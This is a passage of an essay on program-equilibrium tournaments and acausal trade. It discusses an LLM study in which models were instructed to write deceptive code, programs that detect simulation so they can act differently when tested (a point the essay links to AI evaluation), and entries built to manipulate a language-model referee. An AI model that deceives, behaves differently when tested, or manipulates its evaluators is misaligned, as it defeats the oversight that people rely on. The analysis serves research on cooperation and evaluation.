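It still scored well because so many opponents cooperated with it. Another entrant found that all but two of these opponents would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. One would have cooperated because DefectBot's text didn't contain the words "quine", "eval" or "thread".

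Several entrants tried to build more cooperative programs. Before the tournament, a participant proposed MimicBot, which uses the same rule as the ε-grounded FairBot that Oesterheld analysed five years later. Two copies of MimicBot would have cooperated, but the entrants wrote variants with extra conditions. BloodyShrimp, who entered one of these variants, found that most of its mutual defections with non-random programs came from odd conditions in the opponents' code, such as checks on how the other program's source was written.

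Announcements about strategy didn't help either. One participant declared that their program would cooperate only with opponents that would cooperate with CooperateBot, then submitted a program that defected against exactly those opponents.

One reader suggested in a comment on the results that the serious entrants had planned for each other and neglected the simple programs. BloodyShrimp largely agreed, but added that some of them had cooperated with CooperateBot to pass other programs' tests. Programs that detect and exploit random players are easy to write, so the official winners would probably do badly in a second tournament. The scores therefore reflect this group of entrants more than the general merits of acting at random.

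### Why nobody relied on proof

None of the entrants who explained their programs used proof search. A participant had warned that proof search would require a theorem prover able to prove things about itself and the opponent's prover, which is a lot to write for a small contest. Many entrants were new to Scheme, and one submitted CooperateBot partly because their better ideas were too hard to write in that language.

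The program closest to PrudentBot simulated its opponents instead of searching for proofs about them. Its author, nshepperd, removed the part that exploited CooperateBot because it would have made other programs defect. A bug also made the program crash whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's standard command for running code. It averaged 26.55 points in the reruns, barely more than CooperateBot.

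Even a working DupocBot would have had few programs to cooperate with, because hardly anyone in this tournament had written a program to reward provable cooperation. DupocBot could have cooperated with the three CooperateBots, whose behaviour is easy to prove, but it would have scored higher by defecting against them.

### Winning and scoring well

The theory of program games assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, but a prize for first place also gives tournament entrants a reason to lower their opponents' payoffs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* gives the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can occasionally make an opponent lose 100 points, secretly and without losing any themselves. This doesn't help a player get a high score, but a player who wants a high rank always has a reason to do it,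 and would even give up a few points for the opportunity.

Quinn's nine-second delay is a mild example, and a 2014 tournament contains a clearer one. A LessWrong user called tetronian2 had 11 programs play repeated games of exactly 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The lowest scorers dropped out after each stage. TatForTit reached the last three in 32 of 1,000 runs and won all 32. It defected against CheeseBot in round 98, both defected in the last two rounds, and TatForTit won 298 to 293. Each would have scored 300 if both had cooperated throughout, so the defections lowered TatForTit's score by 2 points and CheeseBot's by 7, which eliminated CheeseBot.

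### Simulating the last round

Players of a repeated game can later punish any defection except one in the last round, so if both know which round is last, backward induction leads them to defect from the start. The 2014 tournament offered a way round this problem by letting programs run their opponents to see what those opponents would do later.

One participant described a simple program that uses it:

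1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 98, simulate what the opponent will do in rounds 99 and 100 if both players keep cooperating. If the opponent will defect in either round, or the simulation takes too long, defect.
3. Otherwise, cooperate.

An opponent that defects in round 98 or earlier gains 2 points once and loses at least 4 afterwards. If an opponent would defect in one of the last two rounds, the program defects from round 98 on. The best possible score against this program is therefore 300, and an opponent can get it only by cooperating in every round. Two copies of the program cooperate throughout. Their simulations end because each simulated game is closer to round 100 than the one that started it.

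The three most successful entries, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, all looked ahead to check whether the opponent would punish defection, and cooperated if it would. They shared first place in 963 of the 1,000 runs. TatForTit won another 32, and CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first in the remaining five.

The most elaborate entry, Pip, had almost 500 lines of code for sorting opponents into types, and never got past the first stage. SimHatingTitForTat, which punished programs that seemed to be using simulation to exploit it, had the second-highest average score. It always survived the first stage but rarely the second.

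Simulation helped here, since ordinary tit-for-tat is vulnerable to a defection in the last round. But repetition helped too, because a program could start by cooperating and lose at most a few points to a defector before punishing it, whereas the programs in the one-shot contest had only one move.

### A contest for very short programs

Isaac King ran a contest on the prediction market site Manifold for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Each program received its opponent's code, both players' ID numbers, the history of their match and a function for simulating other programs. A match lasted a random number of games between 1 and 100, so repetition alone could support cooperation. In each game, both programs got 2 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 points and the other got 0. King averaged the points in each match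 so that longer matches didn't count for more.

Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* reports 62 submissions, of which 42 remained after disqualifications for errors and rule-breaking. Every program also played itself. Each program would have scored 84 if all had cooperated and 42 if all had defected.

| Program | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| **Multicore's simulator** | 85.5 | 1 |
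| **Benjamin Cosman's program** | 80.0 | 2 |
| **Daniel Filan's program** | 76.7 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 66.2 | 10 |
| **Average of all programs** | 59.5 | – |
| **DefectBot** | 57.0 | 26 |
| **CooperateBot** | 42.3 | 42 |

Multicore's program simulated what the opponent would do in the current game and in the next two if the program defected twice. If the simulated moves were cooperate, defect, defect, it played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore cooperated with friendly opponents that punished defection, and exploited those that cooperated unconditionally. PrudentBot makes the same distinction in a single game, using proof instead of simulation.

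Some entrants had tried to defeat simulators with programs that detected when they were being simulated. The programs could detect this because King's simulation function left traces, such as its own name. Multicore avoided these traces by writing a compressed version of the code that ran programs in the real tournament.

The programs in second to fourth place mostly relied on lists of how to treat particular opponents. Some weaker entries also cooperated only with certain ID numbers. One entrant explained that the easiest way to make money on the market was to pick a strong program, submit others to help it, and bet on it. Multicore received such help from four programs without arranging it, but calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without that help. The rules listed on Manifold for a three-round sequel allow each participant only one program per round.

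### Tests that opponents can recognise

Simple text matching was easy to fool. In King's contest, one program cooperated if its opponent's code contained the text "r = 1", which sets the answer to "cooperate". Another program, which came fourth, began with that text but then replaced the answer with a rule that defected against all but one of the first 14 entries. Filan recalled, while interviewing Oesterheld for the podcast AXRP, that many people in a tournament he took part in had looked for a piece of text that by itself meant the program would cooperate.

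Simulation is harder to fool, but an opponent can still recognise a test if it can see which program it is playing. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with CooperateBot. An opponent can exploit it by cooperating only with programs that, like CooperateBot, don't read their opponent's code. That opponent passes the test and then defects in the real game, much as Quinn's program did.

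The post then describes a program that inspects its opponent's code. The program looks for every place where the opponent simulates it, replaces the result with "cooperate", and checks whether the opponent could still defect. This correctly approves ε-grounded FairBot, which defects only after a simulation has returned "defect", and it avoids the chain of simulations. But the program defects against a copy of itself, because the copy contains no simulation to replace and the program can't determine what the copy will do.

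An opponent can also pass inspection and then defect. Suppose it simulates the program for one second, copies the result, and defects if the simulation hasn't finished. It looks harmless when the simulation is replaced during inspection, but in the real match it may run out of time and defect. It may also defect against ε-grounded FairBot, which is willing to reciprocate, if it can't confirm that willingness in time.

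A valid proof covers the actual match, so it avoids the weakness of a simulated test, in which the opponent can behave differently. But the entrants couldn't write a practical proof search, and simulation gave a usable answer for most opponents in well under a second. Timing mattered because the limits were strict, and recognising simple opponents mattered because there were so many of them. Simulation, timing and recognition would all matter less in a game between a few well-resourced players who wanted to cooperate and had time to make their programs easy to analyse.

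### Can language models predict what a program will do?

Language models can now read and write such programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tests how well they read them. Its benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They come from a public Python library named after Robert Axelrod, who ran well-known tournaments of the game. A model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against a program that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to find the correct answer.

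A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without following the code. The researchers therefore made a masked version of the code, which removes comments and replaces the names of strategies, and an obfuscated version, which replaces every name with a meaningless string. They also compared the models' immediate answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
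|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, step by step** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **GPT-4.1, step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, immediate answer** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small losses from obfuscation suggest that the better models do follow the code. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model that the researchers tested with and without it. Strategies that use random numbers were harder to predict.

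The scores are less impressive than they look because there are only two possible answers. Always giving the more common one would be right at least half the time, more often than Mistral Small was when it answered immediately. At 88.0%, o4-mini misjudged 29 of the 239 strategies, and an opponent that could choose its own code might look for such cases.

SPARC also tests only part of what a player needs to know. Tit-for-tat and CooperateBot both cooperate for 10 rounds with a cooperator, so the correct answer is the same for both, although only CooperateBot lets an opponent defect without punishment. PrudentBot and Multicore's program each needed a further test to tell such opponents apart. The benchmark also has no questions about how a strategy would respond to a program the model itself had written.

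### Language models that rewrite their programs

In their next experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write the programs. A match had ten stages. At each stage, each player submitted a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the base game. While running, each program could read the other's current code. Before writing its next program, each player saw the opponent's previous program and the history of play. The model first described its strategy in words and then turned it into code.

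The two base games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. You gain 1 point for collecting a coin of your own colour and lose 2 if your opponent collects a coin of your colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. The researchers included the Coin Game because language models' training data contains many descriptions of tit-for-tat but few ready-made strategies for sharing coins on a grid.

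The model Kimi K2 played on both sides, with one of three instructions:

- Maximise your own payoff.
- Maximise your own payoff without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
- Maximise your own payoff and use deception where it helps, including code that misleads a reader.

Players instructed to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents in either game over ten runs. One possible reason is that the opponent reads the deceptive code before the next stage and can then rewrite its own, so the same trick is hard to use twice.

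The instructions changed the programs. The researchers classified the changes players made from stage to stage. Players told to avoid deception mostly added defences against exploitation, and were the main group to imitate their opponents directly. Deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints. Players told only to maximise their payoff mixed exploitation with defence. The pattern was similar in both games.

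These matches can't show how much the models gained from reading code, because players could also cooperate due to the ten rounds each program played or the expectation of meeting again at the next stage. Repeating the matches with the code hidden would isolate the effect of reading it. A single round between final programs would test whether the models can write something like DupocBot or ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperate even when there are no future rounds.

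The researchers also let a population evolve from players with all three instructions, and describe the results as approximate program equilibria. This claim is weaker than the theorems, because evolution compares only the programs that the players happen to write, and they may have missed a better one.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores on SPARC probably understate what newer models can do. The effect of better programming skills on cooperation is harder to guess, because they help a player both verify an opponent's intentions and hide its own.

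### Playing a copy, and strategies in plain language

Because Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both players, each player was in effect facing a copy of itself, sometimes with a different instruction. This may have made the opponent's code easier to understand, since both would tend to write in the same style, so the results may not hold for two different models. The players also saw each other's code, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would cooperate just because it believed its opponent was a copy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner come closer to testing this by adding a type of player based on the similarity programs of Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues.

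Language models also make it possible to hold a contest without code. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* invites people to submit strategies in ordinary language, and every participant can read them. Language models referee by working out what each strategy does against another. This would remove an obstacle from 2013, when many entrants had ideas but couldn't write them in Scheme.

It would also create a new way to cheat. A commenter on *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* expects the best entries to be texts that manipulate the referee into favouring them, whatever the opponent's strategy is. The commenter suggests going back to programs that can examine or run each other. An interpreter for a programming language can't be persuaded to favour an entry, although Multicore's and Quinn's entries show that programs allow plenty of other tricks.

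## Which assumptions separate these models from acausal trade

Entrants in a tournament know that they have opponents and that each program will run as submitted. An agent considering acausal trade doesn't know either of these things about its partner, and it can't read its partner's code. The models of cooperation differ in which of these assumptions they need, and some lose their main result when a single assumption fails.

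### Noticing when the other player changes

CliqueBot, FairBot and DupocBot need the opponent's exact text, and ε-grounded FairBot needs a copy of the opponent that it can run. Other programs need only a measure of similarity or a belief about which program they face. Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about when such information is too weak to support cooperation.

The theorem concerns players who can change what their program does without changing what the opponent's program learns. Duclaux and colleagues say that such a player has undetectable deviations. This means that for any program the player might submit, any information it might receive and any action, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action when it receives that information.

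If both players have undetectable deviations, and neither picks a program at random, the equilibria of the program game lead to exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

1. Take an equilibrium of the program game in which Row's program plays r and Column's plays c.
2. Let x be Row's best reply to c in the original game. Row can switch to a program that looks the same to Column's program but plays x.
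3. Column's program receives the same information as before, so it still plays c. Row now gets the payoff of x against c.
4. Row can't gain by switching, since the programs were in equilibrium. So r was already a best reply to c.
5. By the same argument, c is a best reply to r, and the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.
6. Conversely, take any Nash equilibrium of the original game and two programs that always play its actions. Neither program responds to anything, so neither player can gain by switching.

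In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The theorem does not apply to programs that read each other's full text, because every change is visible to them. Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem with economist Bengt Holmström's result on contracts with people whose effort is hard to observe. An extra signal can improve such a contract only if it gives more information about what the person did.

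Testing Row's program may not show Column whether it will cooperate in the real game. If Column can only observe the program on some sample inputs, Row can submit one that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. Tests therefore deter defection only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test. Duclaux and colleagues see the same difficulty in evaluating AI systems.

The theorem doesn't cover players who choose their programs at random. If Column might submit any of several programs, Row's program might receive any of several beliefs. The definition guarantees a disguised defector for each belief, but there may be no single one that defects on all of them. The theorem also doesn't imply that cooperation is possible whenever some changes are visible. In the library of eight programs, cooperation appeared only above a threshold of transparency.

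### A partner who exists only in the imagination

Suppose Row and Column live in distant parts of the universe, and each can only imagine the other. If Row switched to any other program, Column would still imagine the same Row. Both players therefore have undetectable deviations, so by the theorem, mutual defection is the only possible outcome.

Correctly imagining the other player's program doesn't remove the incentive to defect, because the imagined program stays the same when the real one changes. Suppose both players run DupocBot and each correctly imagines that the other does. Each DupocBot cooperates with the program it imagines, so both players get 2. But if Row switches to DefectBot, Column's program still analyses the imagined DupocBot and cooperates, so Row gets 3.

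Supporters of acausal trade reply that a capable partner would have foreseen the switch. The theorem would then not apply to Column's prediction, because that prediction would depend on Row's actual program. Column might, for example, work out from the laws of physics which agents arise in Row's region and what they do, which requires far more than a general idea of what other agents are like.

The theorem also assumes that Row treats Column's program as fixed when choosing its own. An evidential decision theorist would reject this assumption, since Row's choice may be evidence of what Column chose. For such a reasoner, the theorem shows only that cooperation has to come from correlation rather than inspection.

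### Certainty that the partner exists

Nearly all the models assume that the other player exists. To drop this assumption, let e be the probability that Column exists, and suppose Row gets nothing from a partner who doesn't exist. As with dependency equilibria, a is the probability that Column cooperates if Row cooperates, and b is the probability that Column cooperates if Row defects, but now both are conditional on Column existing.

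Row loses 1 by cooperating whether or not anyone benefits, so an evidential reasoner now cooperates when e(a − b) > 1/3, instead of when a − b > 1/3. Even if the two choices are certain to match, e has to be above 1/3. If a − b is only 1/2, e has to be above 2/3.

In most proposed trades, agents can also choose how much to help. Stuart Armstrong modelled this in a 2017 series of forum posts that begins with *Acausal trade*. His agents never meet. Each exists with some probability and can act only in its own room, where it can give up some utility to raise another agent's. The agents may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. A deal counts as fair if both sides benefit equally.

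In his example with two rooms, each agent finds it cheap to help the other a little and increasingly expensive to help more. Raising the other's utility by h costs h²/2. Each agent thinks that the other exists with probability q, so if both plan to give the same amount h, each expects

qh − h²/2.

Each agent's expected net gain is highest when h = q, where it equals q²/2. If both agents are certain to exist, each gives 1, loses 1/2 by doing so, and gains 1/2 overall. If q is 1/2, each gives 1/2 and expects a net gain of 1/8. Halving the probability cuts the expected gain to a quarter because each agent is less likely to receive help and would also receive less of it. Armstrong calls this the double decrease.

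Having many possible partners can make up for a low probability that each one exists. If an agent can help many others, and helping one doesn't affect the cost of helping another, the gains from all the pairs add up. With q at 1%, an agent would need 10,000 possible partners to expect the gain of 1/2 that it would get from one partner certain to exist. Armstrong thinks there could be enough possible agents for a good deal of trade, but warns that the estimates depend on extreme guesswork.

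Armstrong leaves out deals that agents would supposedly have made before knowing whether they would exist. Under such a deal, every agent would serve one combined utility function that includes the interests of agents that never came to exist. An agent that already exists seems to have no reason to accept this, since it would give up something for nothing. *Acausal trade* acknowledges that allowing such deals could radically change the results.

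### How fast the gains disappear

Treutlein found the same double decrease in a model with many players, each with one of two sets of values. The players have equal resources and can spend them on either set of values, with diminishing returns. Each thinks any other player has the other set of values with probability d. They settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which here maximises the total gain and treats both types of player equally.

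Suppose utility is the square root of the resources spent, and each player has one unit of resources. If everyone spends a share s on the other type's values, a player can expect the average other player to contribute

(1 − d)√(1 − s) + d√s

to its own values. The first term comes from players with the same values, who now spend less on them. The second comes from players of the other type. With so many players, what one player spends in its own part of the universe makes almost no difference to its total.

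If d is 25%, the best share is 10%. Trade then raises the average contribution from 0.75 to 0.75 × √0.9 + 0.25 × √0.1, or about 0.791, a gain of 5.4%. If d is 50%, players share equally and gain 41%.

Treutlein also considers logarithmic utility, where each doubling of resources is worth the same amount. His formulas give these gains over what players would get without trade:

| Belief in the other type | Share given, square-root utility | Gain, square-root utility | Gain, logarithmic utility, 100 units | Gain, logarithmic utility, a billion units |
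|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| **25%** | 10% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| **10%** | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| **5%** | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

With square-root utility, the gain is roughly proportional to d² when d is small. With logarithmic utility and a billion units, halving d from 10% to 5% only roughly halves the gain. A tenth of a billion units is worth 8/9 as much as the whole billion, so even a small share is valuable to the other type, and players who give away 10% of their resources lose very little. Whether doubt ruins a trade therefore depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, which an agent would have to guess for partners it knows nothing about.

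Doubt about how others make decisions has a similar effect. Treutlein divides each type into cooperators, whose choices are correlated, and players who choose independently of them. With two equally common types and square-root utility, the gain falls from 41% to about 0.5% if players believe that everyone who shares their values is a cooperator but only a tenth of the others are.

Having only a tenth of each type be cooperators would make less difference. The cooperators would still share their resources equally, because a player's decision to compromise is evidence about cooperators of both types. With fewer cooperators, the gains and losses from that compromise both shrink. In a population this large, the division of cooperators between the two types matters more than their number.

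Trade of this kind needs agents who reason alike but want different things. An agent has little to gain from trade if everyone else is likely to share its values, and its choice reveals little about the others' choices if they reason differently from it.

The calculations also assume that the players have the same prior probabilities. Treutlein says that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or make the analysis fail completely. A reply on the forum page *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* raises a more basic objection, questioning whether the other universes exist in any sense that would make trade with them desirable.

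### Shared logic

FairBots can cooperate even if they use different or contradictory formal systems, as long as they have a suitable theory in common. It may be reasonable to expect distant agents to share basic arithmetic. But arithmetic only lets an agent work out what follows from a program's text, and an agent with an imagined partner doesn't have that text.

Other models require the players to share something more specific. Players with reflective oracles must use the same oracle, and the folk theorem for simulating programs assumes a shared list of random numbers. Players in one room could agree on an oracle or a list, but distant players would have to arrive at the same one independently. Fourny's players need no shared device, but each must expect the other to accept the same assumptions and carry out the same calculation.

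### Which act counts as cooperating

DupocBot's code contains the labels "cooperate" and "defect" but doesn't mention payoffs. If Column's programmer mistakenly swaps the labels, the result is CupodBot, which a correctly labelled DupocBot exploits, at least in the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues. If both programmers make the mistake and the proof budget is large, both programs defect.

Agents who have never met must work out each other's values before they can cooperate, because cooperating means promoting those values. An agent that guesses wrong makes a sacrifice without helping its partner. Players who can see the payoff table are unlikely to make this mistake.

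Even if agents know each other's values, they still have to agree on terms. Treutlein shows that they can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Row can gain 1 unit of utility by helping Column less, which reduces Column's utility by 1, while Column can gain 2 by helping Row less, which reduces Row's utility by 1. If both do so, Row ends up where it started and Column gains 1, so their original terms were not Pareto-optimal. A simple way to set the weights is to put all utilities on a common scale, for example by giving them equal variance, but Treutlein points out that this can leave some agents worse off than with no deal.

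Bargaining theory offers other answers, but they depend on what happens without a deal. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players would get 3 each in the Nash equilibrium, but one of them can hurt the other badly while losing little. If the bargain takes this threat into account, the player who can threaten gets 4.75 and the other gets 2.5. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter between agents who can't communicate.

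Agents may also disagree about who should be included. In another example, the Nash bargaining solution gives three players about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The third player benefits a great deal from the others' help and offers little in return, so the first two have a reason to leave it out and cooperate only with each other, which would give them 5 each.

In another example, two players get 5 each in the Nash equilibrium and the third gets 15. If the first two cooperate, they get 8 each, but the third gets only 5. No possible outcome gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so any deal that gives the third player at least 15 also gives the other two a reason to leave it.

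Treutlein's folk theorem doesn't settle such disputes, since it supports many deals. Another post in Armstrong's series, also called *Acausal trade*, notes that agents with different ideas of fairness will find it harder to reach a deal, and that any such difficulty makes the trading network smaller. The remaining agents have less to gain, so they may contribute less.

### Programs that bind the player

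In a program game, a player can't replace the program after the opponent has read it. Duclaux and colleagues describe programs as commitment devices and say that company bylaws or a national constitution could also serve as commitment devices. CliqueBot, FairBot and DupocBot all depend on such a commitment. If Row could show Column a DupocBot and then run DefectBot, Row would get a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

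A player that switches programs after being inspected also deviates without being detected. If both players can do this, they return to mutual defection, even though each has read the other's code perfectly. An agent in acausal trade would therefore need to know that its partner won't revise its decision procedure before acting. This requirement is hard to meet when agents can modify themselves.

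Some models need no binding program and let the players choose freely when they act. Spohn's players cooperate because defecting would indicate that the other player defects too, so they must believe that their choices are correlated. Players who watch a joint simulation cooperate because they may be in one, so they must be unable to tell whether they are real or simulated.

### Unequal ability to model the other

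A large agent might be able to predict a small one that can't predict it in return, but this isn't enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma if neither side randomises. The proof of the theorem on undetectable deviations treats each player separately. If only Row can change its program without Column noticing, Row must still play a best reply in any equilibrium, so Row defects. Column can always get 0 by defecting, so it defects too.

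This seems to conflict with Howard's example, in which a slow program does best to cooperate because a fast one copies its move. But if the slow program's author can't check that the fast program will copy, the fast program's author can replace it with DefectBot and get a payoff of 3.

A participant in a forum discussion gives an example in which only one side has to predict the other. In the example, the universe is splitting into regions that can no longer affect one another. In a region that separated before you were born, a predictor will donate $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. If you care about charity and are certain of these facts, burning the money looks worthwhile. You don't need to simulate the predictor, but you need good evidence that it exists and will follow its rule.

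The same participant suggests that an agent could make a commitment while it is still small enough for others to understand. A second agent could examine the commitment and do its part. Once the first agent had grown, it could check that the second had done its part, and reciprocate. The proposal would make one-sided prediction more useful, but each agent has to observe the other at some stage, so it wouldn't work for agents that are never in contact. It would also force agents to make important commitments before they know much.

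### Programs that nobody selected for trade

Models of program games usually begin with programs designed to cooperate. In a forum comment, one critic asks for a model that begins instead with an unselected set, such as every valid program in a very simple language. Programs that trade might be very rare in such a set, and far outnumbered by programs that misunderstand their situation and "trade" with partners that don't exist.

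None of the studies of computed populations answers this objection, because researchers chose the programs or how they could learn. With the common payoff table, a program that cooperates with an imaginary partner gets −1. If every real partner reciprocates and these programs would get 0 by defecting, cooperating yields a higher average payoff only if more than a third of them have a real partner. A program that never meets its partners also cannot find out that it is wrong.

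Armstrong gives further reasons to expect few traders. Agents may be so unusual that others can't work out that they exist, and designers may deliberately build agents that don't trade. He adds that there may be a huge number of agents, which could offset these reasons. But a larger number doesn't make it easier for an agent to decide which others to help, and it increases the number of mistaken traders along with the real ones.

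One reply is that agents don't need each other's source code if their choices are correlated, as in Treutlein's model. This avoids the theorem on undetectable deviations, but cooperation then depends entirely on the correlation.

As with dependency equilibria, the correlation between the agents' choices is hard to estimate. A reply on *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* raises this problem for logical decision theory, in which agents choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever it runs. In the reply's example, a universe often clones you with mutations and makes you play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the imperfect copies. The reply asks how much correlation the most successful version of the theory would assume, but doesn't answer. If a copy exists with probability 1/2 and makes the same choice as you with probability m, whichever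 you choose, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when m is above 5/6.

Treutlein also notes that the players he treats as independent may in fact be correlated. One player's cooperation might even be evidence that some others are less likely to cooperate, for example if they tend to do the opposite of what that player does. In that case the correlation would count against trade.

Another reply, from a participant in the same forum discussion as the charity example, is that agents may not need to predict each other in detail. They could each give some influence to the same simple rule, which the participant calls a contract. A small computation gives the same result wherever it runs, just as 23 + 17 is 40 whoever works it out. Laws and social norms already coordinate people who know little about one another.

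The objection in that discussion is that a large, complicated agent may never follow the contract and may benefit while you waste resources. The participant answers that you don't have to understand any particular agent, because the contract could depend on how many agents of the relevant kind would follow it, and you only need to carry out your part.

Both sides of this exchange are informal arguments, without a theorem or experiment to support them. The proposal makes the prediction simpler, because a short rule is easier to analyse than a whole mind. But each agent still has to estimate how many others follow the rule, and whether they would have followed it if that agent hadn't. The agents also have to find the same rule without communicating, and many simple rules are possible.
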